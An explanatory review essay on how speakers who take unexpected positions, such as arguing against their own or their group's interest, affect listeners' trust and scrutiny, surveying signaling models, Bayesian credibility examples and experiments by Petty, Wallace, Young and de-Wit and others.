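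Kydd compares two warnings. In 1982, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig, who sympathized with Britain, had an envoy warn Argentina's military leader that the British would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but the Argentine leader did not believe it. In 1999, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade for talks with Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milosevic. Russian officials thought NATO was preparing a ground invasion and told Milosevic to take the threat seriously. He accepted NATO's terms. Kydd attributes the difference to Russia's sympathy with Serbia, but acknowledges a rival account in which Russia no longer sided with Milosevic and the threat of invasion mattered little.

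Speakers whose words are not credible may be able to prove themselves by giving something up. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) developed this idea for workers who know their own ability when employers do not. As *Signaling to Experts* summarizes the model, education is pure waste, but it can still serve as a signal because it is more costly for less productive workers. Suppose employers pay 2 units to people with a degree and 1 to everyone else, and that a degree costs productive workers 0.75 and the others 1.5. Only the productive workers gain from getting one, so employers can trust the degree.

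The degree is informative only because it costs some people more than others. If it cost everyone 0.75, everyone would get one, and if it cost everyone 1.5, nobody would. Similarly, suppose the candidate in the river town will lose 500 votes by calling for strict controls. Voters learn something from this loss only if he would accept it when he thinks the river is in danger but not otherwise.

### Why it may take a hawk to make peace

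Richard Nixon had a long record as an anti-communist before he opened relations with communist China as US president in the early 1970s. In *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, Cukierman and Tommasi (1998) ask why politicians sometimes carry out policies that their opponents would have struggled to get approved. They assume that politicians in office know more than voters about what a policy will achieve.

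Their 1995 working version includes a simple model of a referendum. Circumstances favour a large move to the left with probability *p*, a large move to the right with the same probability, and the status quo otherwise. A left-wing leader observes the circumstances and makes a proposal. The leader proposes a left-wing policy when circumstances favour one and also, out of ideology, when they favour the status quo. The leader proposes a right-wing policy only when circumstances favour it strongly enough to outweigh that ideology.

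When the left-wing leader proposes a move to the right, voters can therefore be certain that circumstances favour it. When the same leader proposes a move to the left, the probability that circumstances favour it is only *p*/(1 − *p*). If *p* is 0.2, this is one in four, so voters reject the proposal even when the leader is right. Credibility in this model depends on the combination of politician and policy, so a leader can be highly credible on one proposal and have very little credibility on another.

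The result holds under three conditions. The leader's ideology must be strong enough to tempt them in ordinary times, unusual circumstances must be strong enough to overcome it, and *p* must be below one third. The third condition is needed because voters would accept large changes from anyone if such changes were often necessary. Cukierman and Tommasi suggest that the model could explain why Menachem Begin, a hawkish Israeli prime minister, was able to return the Sinai peninsula to Egypt in exchange for peace. If even a hawk thought the land was worth giving up, moderate voters could infer that the chances of peace were good.

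This seems to conflict with Crawford and Sobel's finding that cheap talk is more informative when people's preferences are closer. Cukierman and Tommasi answer that the hawk's and the moderate voter's preferences are closest when circumstances strongly favour peace, which is when the hawk proposes it. In their model, a proposal also commits the politician to a policy, so it is more than cheap talk.

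The certainty in the referendum model comes from assuming that voters know the leader's ideology. Cukierman and Tommasi relax this assumption in a model of elections, where a party's position can also shift because of internal politics. Voters then can't tell how much of a surprising proposal reflects the facts. In the case that produces policy reversals, party positions vary more than circumstances do, so voters should attribute less than half of the surprise to circumstances. A left-wing party that moves to the right gains votes mainly by moving closer to the centre. The information in its proposal helps its right-wing opponent by persuading voters that circumstances favour the right. The electoral model therefore explains some surprising policies without relying much on persuasion.

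Cowen and Sutter (1998), in *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*, distinguish issues that depend on information, on which everyone could potentially agree, from issues that depend on values. In their model, voters don't know which kind they are facing, and only a right-wing president can credibly signal that a left-wing policy is desirable.

### How people combine bias and expertise

People's judgments can roughly follow the rule even though they rarely multiply odds in their heads. *Source Credibility in Social Judgment* (Birnbaum and Stegner, 1979) tested this with estimates of used cars' value. In the first four of five experiments, 121 students saw a car's standard "blue book" price, an estimate from someone who had inspected it, or both. Some trials instead gave estimates from two people. Each estimator was a friend of the buyer, a friend of the seller or independent, and had low, medium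 or high mechanical expertise.

Birnbaum and Stegner compared three ways in which people might allow for a source's bias. They might form a judgment and then adjust it by the same amount for every source. They might treat the bias as a separate piece of information, which would count for less as the source's expertise increased. Or they might correct the source's estimate before combining it with other information, in which case an expert's bias should matter more. The results clearly favoured the third, as if a student who heard "$500" from the seller's friend took it to mean $470.

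Among the 70 students who judged a fair price, the best-fitting model treated a $500 estimate as $538 if it came from the buyer's friend and $459 if it came from the seller's friend. The students then took a weighted average, with the weight depending mostly on expertise. Using the fitted weights for a car with a blue book value of $550, we calculate that replacing an expert who is the seller's friend with one who is the buyer's friend would raise the judged value by about $57, compared with about $35 for sources with low expertise.

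This is close to what Bayes' rule implies if each estimate equals the true value plus a known bias and some random error. The listener should subtract the bias, then give more weight to more accurate sources. A listener who is unsure of the size of the bias should also give a biased source less weight. The students gave an independent expert a weight of 4.33, compared with 2.63 for an expert friend of the buyer and 2.77 for an expert friend of the seller.

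When listeners correct for a source's bias, an unexpected estimate has an advantage even without extra weight, because the correction pushes it further in the surprising direction. Birnbaum and Stegner give the example of a scientist at a company with nuclear reactors who says that reactors are unsafe, and who might change more minds than an unbiased scientist saying the same thing. They also looked for evidence that people give extra weight to estimates that contradict a source's bias, but what they found was only suggestive.

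The students also corrected more for some people's bias than for others'. In a fifth experiment, 60 students judged cars from several points of view. The model subtracted about $34 from an estimate by the seller's friend when the students acted for the buyer, but only about $15 when they acted for the seller. People may therefore fail to discount a predictable speaker who is on their own side.

A surprising claim can also lower a listener's trust in the speaker. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2015), in *The Bi-directional Relationship Between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, discuss a model in which a reliable source tells the truth and an unreliable one answers at random. Suppose a stranger, whom the resident thinks has an even chance of being reliable, says that the river is in danger. The resident's probability of danger should rise from 0.30 to 0.56, but their trust in the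 stranger should fall from 0.50 to 0.38, because the claim seemed unlikely to begin with. The industry advocate's warning, by contrast, surprises the resident mainly because of who is giving it.

Collins and colleagues found that people use what a speaker says to judge the speaker. In an experiment with 131 people, ratings of a source's reliability changed differently after an expected claim than after an unexpected one, such as that Valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. In another experiment, 91 people rated how convincing claims were, from 0 to 10, before and after learning who had made them. Reliable sources raised the ratings by 1.9 points on average, and unreliable ones lowered them by 0.7. Participants apparently treated some speakers' support for a claim as evidence against it, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio below 1.

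### When the speaker knows the rule

A speaker who understands how listeners reason can choose a messenger accordingly. Letterie and Swank consider a policymaker who favours a project but needs the approval of a sceptical voter. Suppose *t* is 10, the policymaker's leaning is 6 and the voter's is −3, so the voter's estimate of the benefit must rise by more than 3 to win approval. An adviser who shares the policymaker's leaning can raise it by only 2, but one with a leaning just below 4 can raise it by slightly more than 3. The policymaker therefore has a reason to choose a more sceptical adviser, at the risk that the adviser will reject a project the policymaker wants. The voter isn't deceived, because the adviser's leaning is common knowledge and the adviser would have opposed a worse project.

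Speakers can deceive listeners who misjudge their motives. The industry advocate's warning has a likelihood ratio of 8 only if the advocate has the motives the resident assumes. An advocate who secretly owns shares in a water-treatment firm might gain from strict controls, and could make a warning more persuasive by sounding reluctant to give it. If just one in ten apparent advocates were a pretender who always said "danger", the resident's probability after a warning should be 0.58 instead of 0.77.

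Suspicion can even reverse the effect of a message. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) describes scenarios in which negative information about a candidate strengthens a rational voter's good opinion of that candidate. A listener therefore needs independent evidence of the speaker's incentives, such as who pays them and what they stand to lose. Reluctance is easy to fake, and a speaker who wants to be believed has an incentive to fake it.

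## Does it matter whether a speaker gives up their own interest or their group's?

Listeners who can't verify a speaker's incentives can still examine the arguments. Eagly, Wood and Chaiken expected listeners to examine the arguments less when the speaker seems to have overcome a bias, because listeners then have less reason to doubt the position.

To measure how carefully people examine arguments, psychologists give some readers strong arguments for a position and others weak arguments for the same position. If both versions persuade equally well, readers probably paid little attention to the arguments. Joseph Priester and Richard Petty used this method in 1995. According to a later summary by Petty and colleagues, readers found a speaker more trustworthy when he argued against his own interest, and the quality of his arguments then made less difference to their opinions. This happened mainly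 among people who scored low on "need for cognition", a scale of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. People who scored high examined the arguments whatever position the speaker took.

The finding agreed with Wood's results on recall but conflicted with other research on surprise. In that research, people read more carefully when the arguments were better or worse than expected, when most other people unexpectedly disagreed with them, and when a message stressed benefits instead of the harms they expected, or the reverse. Petty and colleagues noticed that no individual speaker had defied expectations in those studies, so readers were surprised but had no new reason to trust anyone. They argued that in the research on speakers, the speaker's sacrifice gave listeners a ready explanation for the surprise.

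Jim H. is an exception, because he sacrificed nothing and his readers still remembered less when he surprised them. But the argument led to a useful test, using a speaker whose position would surprise people without making him seem more honest. Petty and colleagues chose someone who argues against the interest of his own group.

### Bill Johnston's scholarship letter

In their first experiment, 66 White students at Ohio State University read the opening paragraph of a letter about who should receive free tuition at the University of Iowa. The paragraph stated the writer's position but gave no reasons, so students could judge him only by that position. The writer, Bill Johnston, was a Black student whose parents had not attended his university.

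Some students learned that only one person would receive the scholarship and that Bill was a finalist. He recommended either himself or another finalist, David Matthews. The other students learned that the scholarships would go to members of a single group, and Bill recommended either minority students or the children of alumni. The participants, none of whom belonged to either group, rated Bill's trustworthiness and their own surprise from −3 to +3.

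| Whom Bill recommends | Trustworthiness | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Himself | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| David Matthews | 1.86 | 2.13 |
| Minority students | 1.36 | −1.26 |
| Children of alumni | 0.87 | 1.56 |

Bill gained about a point of trustworthiness by recommending his rival. He lost half a point by recommending the other group, but this drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). Both letters surprised readers, so a lack of surprise can't explain why recommending the other group gained him no trust.

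The group comparison involved only about 32 students. The 95% confidence interval for the change in trustworthiness, calculated from the published statistics, runs from a loss of about 1.3 points to a gain of about 0.3. So Bill may have lost a good deal of trust or gained a little, but he probably didn't gain as much as he did by giving up his own chance.

The experiment also had a flaw. The unexpected group letter always favoured the children of alumni, and any writer who wanted to give them free tuition might have seemed less trustworthy. Petty and colleagues therefore ran a further study with 48 people, in which either a Black student without alumni parents or a White student with them supported his own group or the other one. Readers were again more surprised when he supported the other group, but they rated him almost the same (1.42, against 1.38 when he supported his own). This makes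 it more likely that a speaker gains little trust by arguing against his group, but it doesn't support the idea that he loses any.

Bill also seemed less trustworthy in the expected letter that asked for money for himself than in the one that asked for it on behalf of minority students. This difference accounts for about a third of the contrast between the individual and group conditions. Readers may see a personal request as self-serving but not a request for a group, even if the speaker would benefit from both.

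If all minority students had qualified for free tuition, Bill would presumably have qualified too, so when he recommended the children of alumni he was giving up his own interest as well as his group's. Readers gave him credit for the sacrifice when he alone would bear it, but not when he was also asking other minority students to bear it.

### Principled or disloyal?

Petty and colleagues explain the difference by the number of plausible interpretations. Someone who recommends a rival for a scholarship looks selfless, and few other interpretations are plausible. Someone who argues against his own group may be principled enough to put fairness first, or he may be disloyal, and people tend to distrust disloyal group members. Someone who defends his group may likewise be biased or simply loyal. If people don't favor one interpretation over the other, they should trust him about the same whichever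 side he takes.

After rating Bill, the students wrote down why they thought he had written the letter, and their answers allow a partial test. Those who had read about individual finalists mentioned an average of 1.14 personality traits, compared with 0.32 among those who had read about groups. In the individual conditions, 39% of the students who saw him recommend his rival called him selfless or something similar, and 20% of those who saw him recommend himself called him selfish. Nobody who had read about groups used either description. Among students who had read about individuals, those who mentioned selflessness tended to trust him more (a correlation of 0.36) and those who mentioned selfishness less (−0.42).

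These answers support the claim that a personal sacrifice leads to a clear judgment of character. They are weaker evidence that readers of the group letters were torn between two judgments. Readers who were torn might have written that Bill was fair-minded, or that he had let other minority students down, but most readers of these letters mentioned no trait. They may have assumed he had practical reasons for favouring the children of alumni, or not thought about his character. The researchers counted mentions of selfishness and selflessness but not of disloyalty, so the published results can't show whether readers were torn.

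If some readers of the group letters had seen Bill as a man of principle and others had seen him as a traitor, their trust ratings should have varied more than the ratings for the individual letters. The published statistics imply that they varied less, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 for the group letters and 1.4 for the individual ones, so there is no sign of a split. Each reader could still have had mixed feelings and chosen a middling score, but a reader with no feelings about Bill either way could have chosen the same score.

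### Closer reading of the arguments

The second experiment tested whether people read more carefully when a writer argues against his own group's interest. Petty and colleagues gave 288 White students, none of them children of alumni, a newspaper article in which a student at another university proposed that some students at Iowa should pay no tuition in return for working for the university for two years. The writer was either Black with no alumni parents or White with alumni parents, and he wanted the programme either for his own group or for the other one.

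Half of the articles gave strong arguments, such as that the savings would help the university recruit outstanding professors. The rest gave weak ones, such as that the savings would pay for paint, mowing equipment and shrubs. The students at Ohio State had nothing at stake in the proposal, so the researchers expected them to read fairly casually. The students then rated the programme on scales from 1 to 9.

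| Readers | Arguments | Author supports his own group | Author supports the other group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Strong | 5.04 | 5.94 | +0.90 |
| All | Weak | 4.83 | 4.65 | −0.18 |
| Low need for cognition | Strong | 5.00 | 6.07 | +1.07 |
| Low need for cognition | Weak | 5.35 | 4.45 | −0.90 |
| High need for cognition | Strong | 5.08 | 5.80 | +0.72 |
| High need for cognition | Weak | 4.32 | 4.84 | +0.52 |

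Strong arguments produced ratings 1.29 points higher than weak ones when the author supported the other group, but only 0.21 points higher when he supported his own, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Readers apparently paid more attention when he supported the other group, whereas Priester and Petty found the opposite for a speaker who gave up his own interest. The effect is again small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in ratings, much like the effect of expectations on opinion in Wood's thesis.

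Petty and colleagues report no significant overall effect of surprise on opinions. Going against his group made an author clearly more persuasive when his arguments were strong. When they were weak, it made him only slightly less persuasive among the students as a whole, and the drop appears only among those who dislike effortful thinking. Their ratings fell by 0.90 points, a difference that just misses the usual threshold for significance when calculated from the published means and standard deviations.

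These students did not distinguish between strong and weak arguments when the author took the expected side. When he took the unexpected side, the gap between their responses to strong and weak arguments was 1.62 points, compared with 0.96 points among students who enjoy thinking, who had read fairly carefully in both cases. However, the statistical test for this difference was almost exactly at the 5% threshold, and each average comes from only 31 to 42 people.

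The students also rated the quality of the arguments. They gave the same arguments an average of 5.79 when the author went against his group and 5.23 when he did not. This difference is nearly three quarters as large as the one between the strong and weak arguments (5.89 against 5.12). It came almost entirely from the students who enjoy thinking, so even careful readers may have judged the arguments partly by who was making them.

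Research on people who change sides has produced a similar result. *Conversion messages and attitude change* (Lyons, Hasell and colleagues, 2019) studied messages from an activist who had abandoned his earlier position. The messages changed attitudes because people thought the arguments were strong, not because they thought the speaker was credible. Lyons and colleagues infer that such messages make people think harder. This is plausible, but people may also call an argument strong because they have come to agree with its conclusion.

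### When does surprise replace checking?

Petty and colleagues propose a rule that covers both kinds of sacrifice. Surprise alone makes people examine a message more closely. If the position also makes the speaker seem trustworthy, the trust outweighs the surprise and people examine the message less.

In the river town, a candidate who loses votes by calling for strict controls might therefore persuade residents who never look at his evidence. If a worker at the company calls for the same controls, against the wishes of colleagues who fear for their jobs, residents may wonder whether he is brave or has a grudge, and then pay attention to his reasons. He should be more persuasive than an environmentalist who gives the same reasons if they are good, but he could be less persuasive if they are poor, because fewer people would notice the flaws when the environmentalist gives them.

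The candidate's position is safer, but residents who trust him may not study his evidence, which is a drawback if it is excellent. Lyons and colleagues suggest that attitudes based on closer thought may last longer and be more likely to affect behaviour. If so, the worker could persuade fewer people at first but keep more of them persuaded.

The residents also take a risk if they stop checking the candidate's claims because he seems honest, since he may still have a knowledge bias.

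Outside experiments, speakers often sacrifice their own interest and their group's at the same time. A legislator who votes against the party may lose its support at the next election, and an employee who resigns from an AI company to criticize it gives up a salary. Wagner, Vivyan and Glinitzer studied how voters respond to rebellious legislators in Austria, Britain and Germany. They argue that legislators lose the most by rebelling in Austria and the least in Britain, and that the size of this loss should affect what voters conclude. A visible personal loss might settle the question of motive that Bill's readers left open, because a disloyal person has less reason to accept it. Petty and colleagues did not test this, since nothing in the group letters drew attention to the free tuition Bill was giving up.

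### How secure is the distinction?

No single experiment in this research both compared the two kinds of sacrifice and measured how closely people scrutinized the message. The second experiment included only group interest, so the contrast depends on comparing it with Priester and Petty's study, which used different materials. The researchers also measured trust and surprise in one experiment and scrutiny in another. They acknowledge that a direct test would need to measure all three in the same people.

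The choice of groups creates another problem. White students supported the programme more when a Black author wanted it for the children of alumni (5.62) than when he wanted it for minority students (4.75). For the White author, taking the unexpected side made little difference (4.96, against 5.13 for the expected side). Petty and colleagues suggest that White readers may have paid more attention to the Black author's position. But readers also preferred the programme for alumni's children whoever proposed it, by about half a point on average. The design can't separate these explanations, because the Black author's unexpected position and the White author's expected one both favoured the children of alumni.

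A speaker who argues against his group may also be telling outsiders what they want to hear. In *The Effects of Speaker Race on Whites' Affective and Cognitive Reactions*, Gupta (2015) had White participants read an argument that discrimination against Black people no longer exists and that affirmative action is unnecessary. They were more likely to agree when the author was Black, especially if they were highly motivated to avoid prejudice. Such readers might have been reluctant to accept the argument from a White author, so their agreement may have had little to do with surprise. In the tuition experiment, however, the increase in scrutiny did not depend significantly on which author went against his group.

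People also can't choose to join or leave either group. A critic can resign from a company or a political party, and listeners may judge critics who stay differently from those who have left. Petty and colleagues add that some positions against a group's interest won't be surprising, for instance when the group clearly doesn't deserve what it is asking for. Listeners also won't see any disloyalty if they don't think of the members as a group.

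The measure of scrutiny has its own critics. Researchers call arguments strong if they produce mostly favourable thoughts in people told to think about them. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002) discusses an objection by the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe, who argues that this makes strong arguments persuasive to careful readers by definition. This is less of a problem when researchers only want to know who read carefully. But it means that closer scrutiny makes people more responsive to arguments they find appealing, which may not be the sound ones.

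No one seems to have directly replicated the 2001 experiments, although other researchers have retested a related effect. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* reports a study of 1,219 people at nine sites, which confirmed that argument quality matters more to people who enjoy thinking. The effect was much smaller than in the experiment that the study repeated, explaining roughly 2% of the variation. Small differences within a sample of 288 students could also have been overestimated.

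The closest recent evidence concerns news outlets that depart from their usual politics. *How partisan loyalty affects our ability to spot false claims* (Petrova, 2026) describes two experiments by Diane Jackson and Jennifer Hoewe, one with undergraduates and one with adults from across the United States. Participants chose an outlet with a clear political label, then read a conservative or liberal story about mask mandates or the teaching of critical race theory. Every story contained false information. When the story clashed with the outlet's politics, committed partisans reported more mental effort, rated the story less accurate and agreed with it less.

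This looks like the careful reading in the tuition experiment, but Jackson and Hoewe measured effort by asking whether the story was surprising and whether it matched expectations, which is close to asking whether it clashed with the outlet. Partisans also tend to choose outlets on their own side, so a story that clashed with the outlet usually clashed with their own views too, and they may have rejected it for that reason. Because the experiments included no accurate stories for comparison, they don't show whether readers became better at spotting errors or more suspicious of everything.

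## Is an honest but biased speaker believed?

Listeners can doubt a speaker whom they consider completely honest. Laura Wallace, Duane Wegener and Richard Petty showed this in *When sources honestly provide their biased opinion* (2020), using the example of an aid worker who recommends sending help to a region where he once worked. Participants judged him honest, expert and likeable, but found him less credible because they suspected that his connection to the region had skewed his view.

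Wallace, Wegener and Petty call a skewed view "bias" and dishonesty "untrustworthiness". These terms roughly match knowledge bias and reporting bias, but in the 1978 theory, those biases explain why a speaker made a particular statement, while bias and untrustworthiness are impressions of the speaker. A candidate who flatters a crowd of environmentalists has a reporting bias that evening, but a listener might still think he is generally honest.

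According to the abstract in *Laura Wallace*, ExpertFile's profile of the lead author, some earlier researchers treated bias and untrustworthiness as the same thing. A Macmillan psychology textbook similarly pairs the two ideas, explaining that a source gains credibility by seeming "trustworthy or unbiased". Birnbaum and Stegner argued in 1979 that researchers should divide credibility into expertise, bias and the judge's point of view. But the students in their used-car experiments couldn't tell whether the seller's friend was lying about the car or honestly overrated it. More recent work, such as *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, treats bias, expertise and trustworthiness as separate parts of credibility.

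Ohio State University's announcement of the research, *Is that news really "fake" or is it biased?* (2019), pointed out that the distinction between bias and dishonesty matters for news. A reader may doubt an article because its publisher has a slant, without thinking that the publisher made anything up. The same applies to a language model, which may have no intentions at all. In an experiment with 2,144 people, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* measured how much a model reduced people's agreement with misconceptions. The model changed people's minds less if they had first read a warning that it was politically biased.

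The aid worker's history may also be a reason to listen to him, since he knows the region. Wallace, Craig and Wegener found a similar trade-off in 2024, in six studies of people who speak up for a stigmatized group. According to ExpertFile's summary, participants thought advocates who belonged to the group were more biased than those who did not, but also more expert on social justice. The researchers think this is why earlier studies had conflicting results about which advocates are more persuasive. A listener who ignores everyone with a personal connection to an issue will avoid some bias but also lose much of the available knowledge.

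### How a biased speaker differs from an unreliable one

Young and de‐Wit (2025), in *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, use a thought experiment to distinguish bias from other faults. A politician repeatedly defends party policies that you know were disastrous. Someone then asks him about another of the party's policies, which you know succeeded. If he were merely unreliable or dishonest, you would expect him to be wrong again and call it a failure. But you would expect him to praise it, because he praises whatever his party does.

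Their model therefore needs to include the direction of a speaker's bias as well as its strength. An impartial expert tells the truth, an impartial non-expert answers at random, and a biased speaker always supports their own side. The listener is unsure which kind they are hearing and applies Bayes' rule.

Suppose a listener has no opinion about a policy and thinks there is a 60% chance that the speaker is biased. The table shows how confident the listener should be after this speaker praises the policy, and after the same praise from someone who is certainly impartial.

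| Chance that the speaker has expertise | Speaker's side favours the policy | Speaker's side opposes the policy | Speaker is certainly impartial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In this model, a speaker who goes against their own side is exactly as convincing as an impartial one, because a biased speaker never does so and the listener can therefore rule out bias. But ruling out bias doesn't make a poorly informed speaker more convincing than a poorly informed neutral one, so praise from someone who is probably not an expert is weak evidence even when it's a complete surprise.

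Young and de‐Wit tested the model on British participants, who read short dialogues about an imaginary country. In each, James told Anne that a new government policy would be very beneficial or very damaging, and said who had told him. His source was either the head of a policy research institute or a construction worker, and supported the government party, supported the opposition or was neutral. Participants estimated how confident Anne should now be that the policy was good. The researchers excluded 79 of the 224 people they recruited, mostly for failing memory checks, which left 145.

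Participants thought Anne should be more persuaded by a source who spoke against his or her usual side. The model's predictions explained 95% of the variation in average answers across conditions. They were less accurate for individual answers, with a correlation of 0.61. Participants also gave slightly more credit for speaking against one's side than the model predicted, by about 3.5 points on a 100-point scale.

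The largest discrepancy involved a construction worker who normally supported the government but criticized its policy. Participants found him 9 points more persuasive than a neutral construction worker, while the model predicted almost no difference. Young and de‐Wit suspect noise in the model's predictions, because they did not see the same discrepancy with the research institute heads. If the difference is real, participants may have thought a loyal supporter would need an especially good reason to complain.

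These results suggest that people adjust for the direction of a speaker's bias, but they do not show whether people treat sincere bias differently from deliberate bias. Young and de‐Wit accept that bias can be either, but their model uses a single number for both. The participants were also working out what a fictional character ought to think about a country in which they themselves had no stake, which probably made it easier to be reasonable.

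### When a biased speaker changes position

In a second paper from 2020, *Influences of source bias that differ from source untrustworthiness*, Wallace, Wegener and Petty studied speakers who switched positions to show that bias and dishonesty can have different effects. They found that people expect biased speakers to stick to their position more than objective speakers. A switch by a biased speaker is therefore more surprising, and listeners may conclude that strong new evidence caused it, which can make the speaker more persuasive.

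A change of position is less persuasive when it comes from a dishonest speaker. He says whatever suits him, so the change may only mean that his incentives have changed. If an environmentalist who has warned a town about its river for ten years announces that the water is safe, residents have reason to ask what she has found out. If a candidate known for lying makes the same reversal, they have more reason to ask whether someone has influenced him.

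In a second study, of 724 people, Young and de‐Wit also found that a newspaper was more persuasive than their model predicted when it supported the government in one story and criticized it in another. A cartoon character told her friend what neutral experts had found about a tax policy, then showed him how the newspaper had covered it. Participants could work out from any mismatch whether the newspaper was biased, and in which direction. They then saw its front page on a crime policy, for which there was no expert evidence. The two stories were on different subjects, so the newspaper had not reversed its position on either, but people still seem to have given it extra credit for being hard to predict.

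A change of position can also damage a speaker's reputation. During the COVID-19 pandemic, public health authorities changed their guidance on matters such as the public's use of non-medical masks, often after scientific understanding had advanced. Gretton, Meyers and colleagues (2021), in *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes*, described the guidance to 300 people as either consistent or inconsistent. Those who read that it was inconsistent thought less of the scientists and officials. A brief forewarning counteracted such effects.

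This is fairly consistent with the research on biased speakers, though it may seem to contradict it. People who regard scientists as objective see no particular bias for the switch to overcome. They notice instead that the experts were wrong the first time, or seem to have been, which is a reason to doubt their expertise. A biased speaker who switches positions also admits to an earlier mistake, so whether the switch helps would depend on whether listeners give more weight to the evidence that must have caused it or to the earlier error.

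### Suspicion of a hidden motive

So far the listener has known which way the speaker leans. Suspicion arises when the listener thinks the speaker may have another, hidden motive. In experiments published in 1996, the psychologist Steven Fein studied how suspicion affects the correspondence bias, the tendency to take behaviour as a sign of what a person is really like even when the situation explains it. For example, people who read an essay often assume that the writer believes it, although they know the writer was assigned that side.

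Fein found that people were less prone to this error when they had reason to suspect an ulterior motive, such as a wish to win favour. They thought harder about the possible causes of the behaviour and were slower to accept it at face value. Suspicion here means keeping several explanations in mind without yet settling on one, which is different from disbelief.

Eagly, Wood and Chaiken's theory requires the listener to conclude that the facts explain the speaker's unexpected position. But such a position could instead make the listener suspicious, because people have more reason to wonder why someone from industry is calling for strict controls than why an environmentalist is.

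In the table above, the listener's confidence rose to 0.90 when the probable expert praised a policy that their side opposes. If the listener sees a one in five chance that the speaker secretly stands to gain from the policy, so that any bias would favour it, confidence should rise only to 0.75. If the chance is one in two, it should rise only to 0.66, not much above the 0.60 for an open supporter.

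People don't seem to suspect everyone, however. In the experiment reported in *Beware of vested interests*, participants read a claim about chocolate milk and a table of figures that supposedly supported it. The claim came from an industry lobbyist, a speaker for a public health insurer or a university scientist. Participants who solved the statistical problem thought the source was trying to deceive them only when the lobbyist argued for chocolate milk, and not when the lobbyist argued against it.

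The 1978 theory would predict this, since the unexpected position removed the suspicion of dishonesty. But the participants who solved the problem generally rated sources lower on competence, integrity and benevolence than the other participants did, whichever side the source took, although several of these differences were not statistically significant. They may have thought that a source who misinterprets a table is unreliable even if he isn't lying.

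### When listeners recognize the tactic

Experience can teach people to be suspicious of particular techniques. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994), by Marian Friestad and Peter Wright, describes how consumers gradually learn what advertisers and salespeople want and which tactics they use. Once someone recognizes an action as a tactic, its meaning changes. A salesman's compliment on a customer's coat seems much less friendly if she takes it as part of the sale.

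Admitting a small fault is one such tactic. Suppose the spokesman for the river town's company says that it did spill some chemicals last spring, but that its current methods are perfectly safe. The admission goes against the company's interest, so by the augmentation principle listeners should believe it. They would probably be right, because the spokesman has little reason to invent a spill. They have less reason to believe his claim about the current methods, since that is what the company would want people to think. The tactic works if the admission leads listeners to trust that claim too.

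An experienced listener can see that a spokesman may benefit from a small admission. He concedes a little on a point that residents might have discovered anyway and hopes to gain a lot on the point that matters. Presenting both sides of an issue has similarly uncertain effects. The title of a 2024 paper by Wallace and three colleagues refers to cases in which two-sided messages do and do not "alleviate concerns about bias".

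According to the Macmillan textbook, people are less convinced by arguments on issues they care about if someone has warned them that the speaker intends to persuade them. The textbook also suggests that a speaker can seem more trustworthy when the audience does not realize that the speaker's opinion is aimed at them. People who overhear a remark have less reason to think that the speaker chose it to persuade them, although a speaker can arrange to be overheard.

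Fein's work and Friestad and Wright's model raise different problems for the theory of unexpected positions. Fein's suspicious observer thinks a hidden interest might explain the position. Friestad and Wright's experienced consumer may think the speaker chose the position because it was surprising and would make them look honest. This second explanation doesn't require a secret investment or a private grudge, because the speaker gains credibility from taking the position. The more widely people know that unexpected positions are persuasive, the more often they can explain one without reference to the facts.

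Listeners still need not dismiss every concession. A concession works as a tactic only if the speaker gains more than they lose by making it, which is easy to imagine for last spring's spill and much harder for an admission that would close the factory. Listeners can also recognize a tactic and still accept the claim. Friestad and Wright were describing how people cope with persuasion, and a customer who sees exactly what the salesman is doing sometimes buys the car anyway because it is good.

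### How much is proof of sincerity worth?

If a speaker removes every suspicion of a hidden motive, the listener knows what the speaker believes. How useful that knowledge is depends on how the speaker came to believe it.

In the river town example, a resident thinks there is a 30% chance that the river is in danger and hears two people warn that it is. Both would perceive a real danger 95% of the time. When the river is safe, the first would still perceive danger 80% of the time, and the second only 10% of the time. The resident suspects both of saying what the audience wants to hear, and thinks each has a 50% chance of warning of danger even when they perceive none.

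| Speaker | Resident's probability of danger while doubting the speaker's sincerity | Probability after proof of sincerity |
|---|---|---|
| Often perceives danger that isn't there | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Rarely perceives danger that isn't there | 0.43 | 0.80 |

Proof of sincerity removes the reporting bias completely in both cases, but it nearly doubles the resident's estimate in the second case and hardly changes it in the first. The first speaker's warning remains weak because showing good faith cannot reduce the speaker's knowledge bias.

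People may find it hard to judge a speaker's honesty separately from the truth of the claim. *The intentions of information sources can affect what information people think* reports two studies in which participants always knew the facts but were still more likely to classify a claim as false if they thought its source meant to deceive. The first study used six news reports about scientific findings. The second, which used 24 scenarios, is more useful here because it stated the source's intention outright. An impression of honesty may likewise make a claim seem truer than it is.

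People may also be more forgiving of honest errors. According to the title of a paper by Wallace and Levine, which was unpublished when Wallace listed it in her CV, people punish false information less when it comes from biased beliefs than when it comes from dishonesty. This is a reasonable way to assign blame, but a town that spends its money on the wrong problem is harmed just as much if the person who recommended it was sincere.

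The aid worker has the same difficulty. If he resigned when his colleagues chose the other region, they would be surer that he had meant what he said, but they still would not know which region needed the help more. To find out, they would have to compare figures from both regions or ask someone who had never worked in either.

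## Do unexpected positions persuade outside the laboratory?

Some studies of real disputes measure whether an unexpected position makes people trust the speaker more. Others measure whether people believe what the speaker said, or whether they then support a policy or candidate. An unexpected position can affect one of these outcomes without affecting the others. A resident of the river town may admire the former industry man for demanding strict controls and still doubt that the river is in danger. Another may believe the danger is real but oppose the controls because they threaten his job.

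Most of this research is still experimental, but it involves real parties, companies and controversies, so participants already have opinions about them.

### Politicians who help the other side

*Politicians and trustworthiness* (Combs and Keller, 2010) reports three studies in which participants saw political content where a politician either praised an opponent or did something more usual, such as attacking the opponent or praising himself. Participants found the politician who praised his opponent more trustworthy and were more willing to consider voting for him. These results held regardless of party affiliation.

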